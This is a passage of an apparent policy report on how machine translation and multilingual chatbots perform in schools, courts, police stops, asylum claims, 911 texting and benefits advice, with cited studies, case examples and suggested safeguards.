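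The handheld devices have trouble understanding children. Coffey reports that developers have too few recordings of children's voices for AI to handle them well. Children's voices are higher than adults' and their pronunciation is less settled. The devices also fail when a child speaks softly, as shy newcomers tend to. Weidner often gets a translation that makes no sense and works out the meaning from the context.

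A six-year-old cannot read the recognised words on the screen and correct them, as a doctor can. There is little evidence on how often speech-recognition devices fail with children. Coffey's account is based on one classroom and on comments from Becky Huang, a professor at Ohio State University, who points out that software trained on too few Mandarin-speaking children could mark everything they say as wrong. Teachers should therefore never grade pronunciation or reading aloud by software alone.

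*Mitigating Language Barriers in Education* (Poláková, Popel and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to help a Czech publisher translate up to 9,000 online exercises, starting with Ukrainian for refugee children. Native speakers rated the adapted system's translations 7.80 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.41 for the general version. Most errors were in subject vocabulary, where mistakes harm pupils most, and they were especially common in biology.

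One Czech sentence means that gall wasps create the galls (swellings) on plants, but its grammar also allows the reading that the galls create the wasps. Software or a translator who doesn't know biology could choose the wrong reading. Ukrainian also has no equivalent for the Czech name for the grubs of one family of beetles. Seven teachers and language specialists who tried the exercises preferred switching between Czech and Ukrainian to seeing both at once. They also wanted to be able to translate a single word, which lets a pupil read mostly in Czech.

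### Do pupils learn more?

No controlled trial seems yet to have measured what newcomers learn when they are given AI translation or home-language tutoring in school, though related studies have tested parts of the idea. Chalkbeat reports that in 2025 the Trump administration fired nearly all the staff of the federal office for English learners, which also ran a research clearing house, so schools may have to search for new trials themselves. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) is a place to start.

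The largest of these studies is about the language of teaching, not AI. Moletsane, Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive Mobile Learning*, followed 2,931 people in northern Uganda through an engineering course taught by radio and basic mobile phone. Learners chose English, the local language Leb Lango, or a mixture of the two. Those who chose Leb Lango had less schooling and knew less at the start, yet they improved faster and did about as well in the final exam. Because learners chose their language, motivation may explain part of the result, and people who start lower have more room to improve. The course also did not aim to teach English. Moletsane and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Kenya in which teaching in the mother tongue raised literacy in that language by 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large effect, but again not on English.

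The best trial of an AI tutor did not compare languages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, tested tutoring by chat with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Some pupils chatted with human tutors. For others, Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and an expert tutor revised each one until it was fit to send. Pupils with the AI then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. A school would struggle to do this in Somali, because it would need a maths tutor who reads Somali to approve the messages, and that tutor could teach the pupil directly.

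The evidence on learning English is less favourable to translation. *Neural machine translation in EFL classrooms* had learners of English edit texts with Google Translate, then tested them on the vocabulary. Stronger learners still knew the words in a later test, but weaker learners showed a benefit only in the immediate test. The words were legal terms, far from what is taught in a first-grade classroom, but the result for weaker learners may still matter for schools because beginners are the pupils most likely to rely on translation.

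*AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) surveyed 18 teachers who had tried AI conversations in class. One language teacher said that multilingual pupils who used to hold back spoke up more after practising with the AI. This kind of practice happens in the new language, so the teacher's comment supports using a chatbot as a speaking partner more than as a translator.

### AI tutors in several languages

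When a pupil asks a chatbot to explain fractions in Telugu, the quality of the explanation matters more than the quality of the Telugu. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, tested six models on teaching tasks. In one task, the model must pick the cause of a pupil's mistake from four options. For example, a pupil who says that the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 is 4 has confused factors and multiples. In another task, the model chooses the right feedback, and in a third it tutors a weaker model that plays the pupil. The average score on these tasks was 70.9% in English, 67.8% in Ukrainian, 67.4% in Arabic, 66.2% in Farsi, 63.1% in Hindi, 55.3% in Czech and 49.7% in Telugu.

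Two of the six models caused most of the Telugu drop, and the best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not score much lower in other languages than in English. Companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones. Software translated the test questions, so some of the gap may come from translation errors. In Czech, the tutor switched between formal and familiar address so often that it became distracting, and a newer model might do the same. Gupta and colleagues advise schools to test a model in the pupil's language on the actual task, and that advice still holds.

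Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, tested which language hints should be in. A weak model, acting as the pupil, tried 250 primary-school maths problems in each of 11 languages. When it got one wrong, a stronger model, acting as the tutor, wrote a hint and the weak model tried again. The researchers measured the gain as the rise in correct answers divided by the starting level, so a rise from 10% to 14% correct counts as 40%. With instructions in the pupil's language, English hints produced an average gain of about 20% in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. A tutor working entirely in those languages produced about 18%, and English hints translated by software produced about 12%.

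It would be a mistake to give a Swahili-speaking child English hints because of this result. The "pupils" were models, which work better in English, whereas the child understands Swahili better. The drop from 20% to 12% when software translated the same hints is more relevant, because it shows that translation can spoil a good explanation.

*From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) found that several Mongolian university students switched from Mongolian to English or other languages because the answers seemed more complete or reliable. A newcomer with little English does not have that choice. Newcomers also may not get reliable help with the new language's grammar. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) notes that models have tended to be better at surface grammar than at reasoning about grammar, and better in high-resource languages.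 *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) calls the potential of AI tutors for people learning African languages largely unexplored.

### Translate the lesson or teach the language?

In *‘Instant Support’*, Brizard (2025) argues for wider use from his own experience. Jean-Claude Brizard, who later ran public schools in Chicago, came to New York from Haiti at twelve. He spoke several languages but no English, and his school had no classes for pupils like him. He wonders how much sooner he would have stopped feeling like an outsider if he had had a tool that translated instantly. A pupil who understands nothing for a year falls a year behind in every subject. Huang describes not using the native language as "sink or swim".

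Opponents think translation tools remove the work through which people learn a language. Baba-Ahmed (2026), author of *AI translation tools are reshaping ESOL, but not for the better*, teaches English to speakers of other languages and asks beginners to write about their daily routine because their attempts show how their writing is developing. The superintendent of the Virginia district calls translation devices "more of a crutch in the classroom" and lets pupils use them only when necessary.

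Whether a newcomer should use translation software depends on what the lesson is meant to teach. If a fourteen-year-old who studied chemistry in Kharkiv and reads Ukrainian well joins a chemistry class in Ohio, a translated worksheet lets her keep learning chemistry. If the lesson is meant to teach her to write a paragraph in English, the software would do the exercise for her, though she could still plan the paragraph in Ukrainian and then write it without help. Teachers should not enforce this with AI-writing detectors, which, Chalkbeat reports, tend to falsely flag non-native writers' work as AI-generated.

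Translated text does not help a pupil who cannot read the language. ASD warns that most of its multilingual pupils are not literate in their home language, so a translated page gives them a second text they cannot read. For a six-year-old, a spoken explanation, a picture, an experiment or time with someone teaching her to read works better.

Critics also worry that AI lowers the level of what pupils read, though this applies more to simplified English than to translation. For example, "Plants use sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into glucose" might be simplified to "Plants make food from the sun." A pupil who reads only the simplified version will not recognise "carbon dioxide" or "glucose" in the examination, whereas a good Ukrainian translation keeps both. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, fears in the Chalkbeat article that simplification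 will deepen an existing gap, since English learners already miss out on grade-level work. ASD's answer is to use the simplified text together with the original.

Translated stories can also bore pupils. The company behind Amira, an AI reading assistant, began its Spanish lessons with stories translated from English, then commissioned stories by native Spanish writers after pupils lost interest.

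Two children can talk to each other by passing a translator back and forth, but a child who listens to translated lessons through headphones all day may not speak to anyone. Weidner gradually withdraws the devices as the children's English improves, partly out of concern that their second-grade teacher may not use them. A teacher can note every few weeks how often a newcomer speaks to classmates, and in which language. If neither the amount of talk nor the share of English has risen after a term, the pupil needs more language teaching and less translation.

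Language lessons can also take newcomers out of other subjects. Of the 42 Czech teachers whom Poláková and colleagues surveyed, 83% said their schools offered newcomers separate Czech lessons, but 71% of pupils took them in place of another subject. A child who misses biology to learn Czech could use the Ukrainian exercises to catch up at home without missing any Czech lessons. The school may have to lend her a computer or print the exercises, because in a 2023 survey of Ukrainian refugees in Czechia, school-age children in 47% of households had little or no access to a computer.

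## Courts, police, asylum and emergency lines

Courts, police forces, asylum offices and emergency lines use much the same software as schools and hospitals, but they act on people's exact words and often hold a changed story against the person who tells it. If a school mistranslates a pupil's plan, the parent can ask for another meeting and the school can rewrite the plan. A suspect has no such remedy when an officer's phone mistranslates an answer, because the English version goes into a file and a prosecutor may read it out in court a year later.

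### How an early error lasts

Suppose officers are investigating cash missing from a bar and ask a Mexican cleaner about that evening. He answers, "Sí, tomé, pero poco." In much of Latin America this means "Yes, I had been drinking, but not much." But "tomar" also means "to take", so translation software may produce "Yes, I took some, but not much", and the officer notes down what looks like a confession. At the trial a qualified interpreter translates the cleaner's denial correctly, and the prosecutor says he has changed his story. Unless somebody recorded the Spanish, his lawyer will struggle to prove that the first translation was wrong.

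People who have been through criminal proceedings describe a similar sequence in *Interpretation and Translation Directive* (2026), a policy brief from Fair Trials, a Brussels campaign group. They say that police record misstatements as fact and rush people into signing papers in a language they do not understand, and that good interpreting at the trial cannot fully repair the damage. Their accounts concern missing or untrained interpreters, but a software error enters the file in the same way.

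The European Court of Human Rights accepted this reasoning in *Baytar v. Turkey* (2014). Police had questioned a woman in custody without an interpreter, and the court doubted that she knew what she was giving up when she waived her rights to silence and to a lawyer. It found that the lack of an interpreter at this early stage had undermined the fairness of the proceedings as a whole. A 2010 European Union directive entitles suspects to free interpreting in police interviews, hearings and meetings with their lawyers, and to translations of essential documents. The directive covers only criminal cases, so a tenant facing eviction or a person seeking asylum cannot rely on it.

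The most detailed European advice on interpreting in court comes from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ). Its *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026), adopted in June, tell judges to have the speaker clear up an ambiguous statement on the record rather than expect the interpreter to settle it silently. A good interpreter would have told the officer that "tomé" can mean "I drank" or "I took", and the officer could have asked which one the speaker meant. Translation software normally picks one meaning and gives no sign that there was another.

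CEPEJ also wants interpreters to keep a speaker's pauses, hesitations and false starts, because they are part of the evidence. Speech recognition software often leaves them out, and a language model may edit out the rest. A witness who says "It was Tuesday, no, Wednesday, I think" may appear certain that it was Wednesday. This can make a liar more believable or damage the credibility of an honest witness who sounds less sure under later questioning.

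CEPEJ does not rule out automated interpreting, but it asks courts to use it openly, with human oversight and with care that matches the risk. Courts should aim for communication as good as a professional interpreter in the room would provide. The French edition of the guidelines, *Lignes directrices pour une interprétation de qualité dans les procédures judiciaires* (2026), includes a notice that a translation system helped to produce it.

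When no qualified interpreter is available, CEPEJ suggests only human alternatives. A court in Vienna that cannot find a Somali interpreter could appoint an authorised one in Berlin to work by video. If nobody interprets between Kyrgyz and German, one interpreter can work from Kyrgyz into Russian and another from Russian into German. CEPEJ treats this relay as a last resort because each step adds errors and delay. For a hearing in a rare language, the judge should take short questions one at a time, record both the original speech and the interpreting, and note in the file why the court made an exception.

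### Two systems in California

The Superior Court of Orange County, California, translates court information and documents with software called the Court Application for Translation. *Navigating AI in court translation*, from the National Center for State Courts, describes how the court set it up. Staff adapted Microsoft's Azure translator, began with Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages most in demand, and hired certified translators and interpreters to check quality. They track errors to improve the system and put a disclaimer on each translated document.

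NCSC's advice to other courts follows the same lines:

- have certified people review the output regularly
- keep the software inside the court's own secure network
- tell readers that a machine translated the text, and give them a way to report mistakes
- start with a narrow use and expand slowly
- include interpreters and native speakers in the group that runs the project

NCSC also recommends training the software on the court's own glossaries and forms. A court should test whether this helps, since similar training at Seattle Children's Hospital made a difference only in Vietnamese. *Navigating AI in Court Translation*, from the State Justice Institute, credits Orange County's combination of software and certified review with better accuracy, lower costs and faster cases. Neither organisation gives figures, so another court cannot tell how much it would save or how many errors the reviewers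 catch.

From about 2020, California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, supplied an app that transcribed and translated speech for clerks and visitors. Legal-aid advocates obtained records of the conversations and described them in an August 2026 letter to the council, CRLA's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026). At least 32 of the state's 58 county courts had used the app at clerks' windows, self-help centres and other counters. The table gives some of the app's errors.

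| Who was speaking | What the person meant | What the app produced |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speaker asking for court papers | I have a DUI (a drink-driving case) | "I have an IUD" |
| Clerk explaining a plea | No contest | "No hay competencia" (there is no competition) |
| Clerk giving a deadline, probably 17 January | By 1/17 | Before 1:17 on this date |
| Spanish speaker seeking a restraining order | I am afraid they might do something to me | "I'll be scared If you do something to me" |
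| Punjabi speaker | I do not have so much money | I have so much money |

The DUI error began in the speech recognition. Spanish speakers in California use the English abbreviation, but the app wrote it as "DIU", the Spanish abbreviation for the contraceptive device. The translation program correctly translated "DIU" as "IUD". The clerk asked what paperwork the visitor wanted and finally said the court had no cases for them. In another conversation, a visitor typed "diguay", which is how "DUI" sounds in Spanish, and the app left it unchanged. The visitor was trying to explain that a previous DUI prevented them from getting a licence for three months. The clerk missed this and offered more time to bring the licence in.

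Some errors were in the English on the screen, where the clerk could have caught them by reading it before moving on. One clerk seems to have been telling a visitor with a $700 fine about a form for asking the judge to lower it. The app transcribed this as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" and translated that accurately into Spanish. In the worst conversation, the app produced strings such as "Honda navi", probably because it had misidentified the language. The clerk told the visitor "you don't make sense" and then "We're done."

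The advocates chose these examples to make a case, and they give no error rate. The dated conversations are from 2021 to 2023, and speech recognition has improved since. But the courts' own evidence supports their criticism. Staff had complained that the app misheard people and got legal terms wrong. In June 2025 NCSC reported to a Judicial Council subcommittee that the app was meant as a last resort for short, simple exchanges. Only a portion of the Spanish conversations had been reviewed, and none in other languages. The courts stopped using the app in April 2026.

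We know about these errors only because the app saved its transcripts. An untrained relative who interprets at the same window leaves no record. Any court that uses a translation app at its counters should therefore keep both the original speech and the translation, protect them like its other case records, and have a translator read a monthly sample in each language.

Removing the app does not by itself help anyone. Several California courts still tell people to bring a friend or relative to interpret, according to CRLA. One is Orange County's small claims court, although the same court pays certified translators to check its documents. In Yuba County, staff gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence the English forms for a restraining order and told her to use Google Translate. In Los Angeles, a judge in an eviction case refused to wait for a Spanish interpreter and ruled before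 the interpreter arrived.

### Ireland's trials

The Irish Courts Service is considering software for interpreting as well as for translating documents. Its chief executive, Angela Denning, told a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that it was trying out a tool to support interpretation in court (RTÉ, *'We're not going to have hologram judge', AI Committee told*). The service aims to save money on translation and interpreting, which cost about €4 million a year (Murphy, 2026, *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*). It would use the software for small procedural matters and keep human interpreters for trials.

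That division is sensible if someone enforces it. Setting a new hearing date is procedural, and a clerk can write the date down in figures. But if the judge asks in the same hearing whether the defendant agrees to his bail conditions, the hearing has moved to a matter that could send the defendant to prison, and the court should stop and call an interpreter.

There is some reason to think the service will drop the tool if it performs badly. The Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'* reports that the service has already held back a chatbot for staff, software for anonymising judgments and an assistant for judges because their accuracy, completeness or risk was unacceptable. The service is still testing the interpretation tool, which it says needs further development.

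The service's most successful trial, described in TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), was of software that transcribes hearings in English. Staff checked more than 30,000 transcribed words from courthouses around the country and found 585 errors. The service reports an error rate of 2.2%, although these figures imply slightly under 2%. Poor sound caused far more trouble than Irish accents. Users must check any passage against the original audio before relying on it.

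Even this low error rate would be a concern for interpreting. A five-hour hearing at 120 words a minute contains 36,000 words, so an error rate of 2.2% would leave nearly 800 wrong. Someone searching an English transcript can tolerate those errors because they can check the recording. When software interprets a hearing, the translation program may treat the wrong words as correct, and the defendant has no time to replay anything. Romanian or Yoruba spoken into a poor courtroom microphone would probably produce more errors than English does.

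### Asking to search a car

On 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke little English, so Wolting questioned him in the patrol car through Google Translate on a laptop, according to Zoukis's *Federal Court Suppresses Evidence Where Consent to Search Vehicle Obtained*. Wolting typed something like "Can I search the car?" The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches* quotes the Spanish translation as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" "Buscar" means "to look for", so the sentence literally means "Can I look for the car?"

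Wolting took the reply as consent, searched the car and found drugs. Prosecutors charged Cruz-Zamora with two counts of possessing drugs with intent to distribute, and his lawyers asked the court to exclude the drugs as evidence.

American police normally need a warrant or consent to search someone's property, with some exceptions, including for cars. When they rely on consent, the prosecution has to prove that it was clear and freely given. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, federal judge Murguia (2018) found that Cruz-Zamora had not given unequivocal consent when police sought it through Google Translate. The prosecution could still have used the drugs found in the search as evidence under the good-faith exception, which covers officers who reasonably rely on something that turns out to be invalid, such as a faulty warrant. Murguia refused to apply the exception because it was unreasonable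 to rely on Google Translate to obtain consent.

Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* mentions two cases in which other courts were less strict about the same verb, holding that "buscar" was enough to tell a person that an officer wanted to search. In the later case that Techdirt reports, the software chose a better word, "registrar", the ordinary Spanish verb for searching a place or a person. The judge still ruled against the police because the prosecution offered no evidence of what the word meant and the recording contained other translation errors.

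These cases make it hard for a roadside officer to know whether a search will stand up in court. The officer cannot check the Spanish, and a judge may later reject a correct translation because nobody proved that it was correct. Back-translation might have revealed the problem with "buscar", but it cannot show whether the driver understood.

A police force can avoid most problems with translating requests for consent because officers use the same few words every time. A translator can write "¿Me permite registrar su vehículo? Puede decir que no" ("Will you allow me to search your vehicle? You may say no") once, and the force can print it on a card for the driver to read and sign, or record it for drivers who cannot read. If the driver answers with anything other than a plain yes or no, the officer should ring an interpreter or treat the answer as a refusal.

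Newer tools have made live translation easier for police to use. Axon, an American maker of police body cameras, announced a translation assistant for its cameras in 2025 and advertises more than 50 languages. A camera that keeps the original audio and the exact translation would give a court better evidence than Wolting's laptop did. It would not make the driver's consent any clearer, and officers who can start a translated conversation by pressing a button may be less likely to call an interpreter.

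Slator reports that the Ministry of Justice has tried out software in prisons in England and Wales. The software interprets and produces line-by-line transcripts in around 100 languages. The minister told the House of Lords that new contracts also require interpreting companies to work with the ministry on AI. Prisons are a reasonable place to test the software for conversations about meals and visiting times, but Fair Trials points out that prisoners also need interpreting at disciplinary hearings, where a misunderstood allegation can lead to further punishment.

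### Asylum claims

Asylum seekers often have little evidence except their own account, which they give at the border, on a form, in an interview and perhaps before a judge. In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 allows a judge to count any inconsistency between these versions against the applicant, even one on a minor point. A different translator or program may handle each version and introduce inconsistencies that were not in the applicant's own words.

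Court and colleagues cite two press reports from 2023 of automatic translation errors in applications that failed. In Rest of World, Andrew Deck wrote about a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan. She had said in her interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but the English version of her written statement mentioned other people. The court rejected her claim because the accounts did not match. A translator who later went through the papers found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we". In the Guardian, Johana Bhuiyan described a woman who had called her abusive father "mi jefe", Mexican slang for "my dad". The software translated it as "my boss", and her application failed.

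These are individual cases, told by people who work for refugees, and current software would probably handle "mi jefe" better. Pronouns are harder because many languages leave them out. In the California restraining-order case, "si me hace algo" could mean "if he", "if she", "if they" or "if you do something to me". The software has to use one of these, and in a statement about persecution the wrong one can change who appears to have attacked whom. Nobody seems to have counted how many claims fail because of such errors. Most applicants would never find out, because they cannot read the English version that the judge relies on. Giustini's research on machine-translated asylum questionnaires in Britain suggests that the problem occurs there too.

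The best protection is for an interpreter to read the English statement back to the applicant in her own language before she signs it. A lawyer or charity can do this by telephone in an hour or so, even if a machine wrote the first draft. The original should stay in the file. An official who notices a discrepancy should have a translator compare the original with the English before asking the applicant to explain it, because she cannot explain an error she has never seen. CEPEJ gives the example of an asylum hearing where an interpreter works through headsets as the applicant speaks, so that she can tell her whole story without interruption while the judge watches her.

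### Texting 911

The Ohio 911 centre that accepts text messages in 55 languages serves a city of 900,000 people. It began accepting texts in early 2019 for deaf people and callers who could not safely speak, and added translation later. Lara Downing, the social worker who co-wrote the study, wanted to know what to tell the refugees her team supports. She and Sara Court, a linguist, visited the centre in September 2025 with two colleagues, who brought phrases from real text messages in Arabic and Nepali.

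Promotional material told residents they could text in their native language, but no press report listed the 55 languages. Court and colleagues had to get the list from the centre and found some of the county's most common languages missing. The supplier advertises that it uses Microsoft Azure, the same family of software that Orange County's court adapted. In Ohio, however, the staff had received no evaluation data, Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data, and no translator checked any messages at the time or afterwards. Ohio had detailed rules for buying and using AI, but the city had none.

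The Arabic service was designed only for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. A Syrian who needs help would probably write "biddi" for "I want" instead of the standard "urid". The tester's messages in everyday Arabic caused clear difficulties.

The software recognised Nepali only in Devanagari, the script used in Nepali books. Most of the area's Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese refugee community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters, writing "I need help" as "malai maddat chahiyo", for example. Downing's Nepali-speaking colleague was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the symbols. The service also accepted messages in non-Latin scripts only from AT&T customers, so Nepali speakers with any other phone company could not use the translation at all.

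The dispatcher sees both the original message and the English translation, but usually cannot read the original. The sender cannot see the translation or which language the software detected, and is not told that a machine is translating. If the software mistakes Nepali written in Latin letters for another language, the dispatcher may not know to send an ambulance while the sender waits for one.

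Court and colleagues want both the sender and the dispatcher to see the translation and the detected language. The sender is more likely to know some English than the dispatcher is to know some Nepali, so the sender may spot an error. They accept that long warnings could slow people down in an emergency, and note that nobody has tested how much. One line would be enough, such as "A computer is translating. If you can speak safely, call 911 and say the name of your language." A translator could prepare that line in every language and script that the centre's community uses.

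The service does meet a need. A woman hiding from a violent husband cannot talk to an interpreter, and a rough translation within seconds is far better for her than none. Interpreters took part in only about 0.6% of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024, although 6.4% of local residents aged over five speak English less than "very well". Some of the difference must come from people who manage in English or have a relative call. If some of it comes from people who are afraid to call, translated texting could bring in emergencies that the centre now misses. The supplier says the aim is to respond faster to people with limited English, but nobody is measuring whether responses are faster.

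To start, Downing's team could collect a hundred of the emergency messages the centre is most likely to receive, in the everyday Arabic and Latin-letter Nepali that their clients use. The centre could test the software on these and withdraw any language in which it fails. For the remaining languages, dispatchers could send questions that a translator has already written, starting with one that asks for the address. Court and colleagues reasonably suggest that 911 may not be the best telephone service for trying out automatic translation. A city's line for reporting potholes would produce the same kinds of error without putting lives at risk.

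### Shortage, cost and the reply

Court administrators respond to these criticisms by pointing to the shortage of interpreters. Grace Spulak of NCSC says that translators and interpreters are scarce and in high demand, so AI can help as long as people review its output. The Thomson Reuters Institute, which works with NCSC on AI policy, describes the shortage as a barrier to due process that can affect people's liberty and housing. In the Los Angeles tenant's case, the judge would not wait for an interpreter. Repeated postponements for lack of an interpreter also harm people, especially those in jail.

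The other argument is about cost. The Irish Examiner's *Courts Service spent more than €5m on interpreters over last 18 months* (2025) reports that the service spent €2.99 million in 2024 and €2.09 million in the first half of 2025. Interpreters worked in 76 languages in 2024.

Interpreters reply that the courts have helped to cause the shortage. The Irish Times' *Translators complain of ‘ridiculous’ pay and conditions while providing services to State* (2026) reports that some earn as little as €11 a day if a court postpones a case at short notice. Few qualified people will keep a day free on those terms. CEPEJ recommends paying interpreters for preparation and waiting time, with a minimum payment for late cancellations. Lawyers across Europe told Fair Trials that low pay and the lack of official registers were keeping standards down. Better pay will not quickly produce Rohingya interpreters,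 but it would help courts keep the Polish and Romanian interpreters they already have.

The administrators' arguments about cost and scarcity also apply to different languages. The savings would come mainly from the languages with the most hearings, which in Ireland are Romanian, Polish and Portuguese. Interpreters are scarcest for languages such as Rohingya and Kinyarwanda, for which software is usually weakest and courts have the fewest people who could test it. A tool good enough to reduce spending on Romanian interpreters may therefore not help Rohingya speakers whose cases keep being postponed.

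Saving on interpreters can create costs elsewhere. Suppose an interpreter costs €150 for a short hearing, and a serious translation error leads to a second hearing that costs €3,000. Free software would then save money only if it caused a second hearing less than once in 20 times, and that leaves out the harm to the person concerned. In a Kansas drugs case, the prosecution lost its evidence because of a free translation.

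The administrators' case is strongest for written documents, where a translator can review a machine's draft before anyone relies on it, which is usually quicker than translating from scratch. A court that translates its forms and notices this way could spend the hours it saves on hearings and police interviews that lack an interpreter. The case is weakest for a suspect's first interview, because nobody can review the translation before the suspect has to answer the next question.

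## Answering questions in the person's own language

When someone asks a chatbot a question in Chinese and it answers in Chinese, a checker has no English original to compare the answer with, as they would for a translated court form. Suppose the answer gives $2,500 a month as the income limit for food benefits. To check that figure, someone has to read Chinese and know the benefit rules. Even caseworkers struggle with the rules, since some help clients with a dozen or more programmes (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs in social services*).

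People already ask chatbots for help in their own language. Of the conversations analysed in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 39.3% were in languages other than English. The researchers suggest that people may use ChatGPT as a go-between when dealing with employers, health services and government offices.

### Direct answers and answers through English

An office can build a question-answering service in two main ways. With direct answering, a language model reads a question in Chinese, for example, and answers in Chinese using what it learned in training. With answering through English, software translates the question into English, searches official pages for the rule, writes an English answer from what it finds, and translates that answer into Chinese. An office in Berlin would use German instead of English.

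Answering directly in the person's language avoids translation errors, but the model may give an outdated rule or another country's rule, and it has usually learned less in languages with little training text. Answering through English bases the answer on a current official page and leaves an English version that officials can check. But it requires two translations, and an error in translating the question can lead the search to the wrong rule, while an error in translating the answer reaches the reader.

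A prototype for New Jersey's part of SNAP, the American food benefit once called food stamps, falls between the two. It finds the official text and then answers in the language of the question, which saves a translation. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2025) explains that staff can trace every answer to specific wording on the original website. However, officials who read only English get no English answer to check.

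### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (August 2026) tests direct answering. Its 23 physicians and medical experts prepared 1,000 test items in each of nine languages, and two bilingual experts checked every translation. The table averages the scores of five of the 14 models tested on three of the four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
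|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 93% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 88% | 92% | 83% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 73% | 72% | 68% | 68% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 80% | 80% | 77% | 75% | 44% | 17% |

The three commercial models lose little in Swahili and between 4 and 13 percentage points in Zulu. Differences of two or three points could be chance, because each figure is based on only about 225 questions. Qwen2.5, an open model that an office might run on its own computers to protect personal data, does no better than guessing in Zulu.

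Across all 14 models and all the multiple-choice and logic questions, average scores were 2.1 to 3.8 points lower than in English for German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 points lower for Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 points lower for Swahili and 28.9 points lower for Zulu. The weaker models account for much of the loss in Swahili and Zulu, so an office should look up the results for the model it plans to use. All three models specialised for medicine did far worse in the lower-resource languages, so choosing one of them would not have helped.

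Members of the public need written answers more than multiple-choice ones, but the evidence on written answers is weaker. Another language model scored them from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six higher-resource languages and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Across the ten models tested on written answers, 10.3% of English answers scored below 3, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. At least half of the answers in those two languages had problems with medical terms.

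Medical experts checked the scoring model only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. It agreed well with them in Thai but very poorly in Japanese (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4's good scores in Swahili and Zulu are therefore encouraging but unconfirmed.

### Rules from the wrong country

Benefits and taxes depend on where a person lives. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their English answers and China's rules in 53.3% of their Chinese ones. None of the 240 Chinese answers that the four American models gave under that instruction assumed American rules. A New Jersey resident who asks in Chinese without saying where she lives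 could therefore get an answer about China's system.

Without that instruction, the models more often compared several countries or kept to general principles, but the American models still assumed China's rules in 42.9% of their Chinese answers. Real questions would give more clues than these bare phrases, and the test covered only two languages. An office can tell its chatbot which country's rules to apply, which should remove most of the problem, although Wang and Suresh did not test this. For general chatbots, they recommend asking where the person lives or stating at the start which country the answer covers.

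Rules can also differ between states within one country. Molin's website, SNAP Screener, has a separate chatbot about food benefits for each state, because Molin considers applying one state's rules to another a major opportunity for error.

Naming the place in the question does not remove the difference in answer quality between languages. Knowles, Azadi and colleagues, in *Évaluer et atténuer les différences de performance des GML* (2026), asked three small models 104 questions about Canadian rules in English and French. Human annotators recorded whether each answer was complete and whether it contained any error. One question was when children in Ontario should get a combined vaccine, and the correct answer is at 2, 4, 6 and 18 months. An answer that lists only three of those ages contains no error, but a child whose parent follows it misses a dose.

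Of the 312 answers in each language, 62 in English and 39 in French were complete and free of errors. Another 137 English answers and 175 French ones were incomplete and contained errors. Some answers recommended the hepatitis B vaccine from birth, as American authorities then did, although Ontario gives it at 12 or 13. Translating the French questions into English and the answers back into French narrowed the gap, but with one model, nine more answers contained errors. Knowles and her co-authors report that large commercial models did much better overall in later experiments, but the gap between the languages remained.

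That gap was once far wider in some languages. Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024), in *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, asked ChatGPT about children's vaccines in 32 languages and compared the answers with the Canadian standard. Scores ranged from 91% in English to 9% in Thai.

How people write a question also affects the answer they get. *MIRA* (2026) found that five models consistently left out more of the key medical content when the wording of a question suggested that the person knew little about health. An office should therefore test its chatbot on questions as people type them, including any spelling mistakes.

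### One question about food benefits

Suppose a state's rule reads "A household of three qualifies if its gross income is no more than $2,500 a month". Until September the limit was $2,430. A mother writes in Chinese: "There are three of us, and my husband earns $30,000 a year before tax. Can we get help with food?" His salary is exactly $2,500 a month, so the family qualifies.

A model that answers directly relies on the income limit it learned in training. If it learned last year's limit, it will tell her that the family earns $70 a month too much. If it assumes China's rules, it may describe *dibao*, the Chinese minimum-income benefit. Both answers would read as smoothly as the right one. If the model wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she will probably never apply, so no caseworker will see the mistake.

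Answering through English can go wrong at each of its four steps:

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the question | "There are three of us" | "There are three children", so the software looks up a household of five |
| Find the rule | This year's page, $2,500 | An old page, $2,430 |
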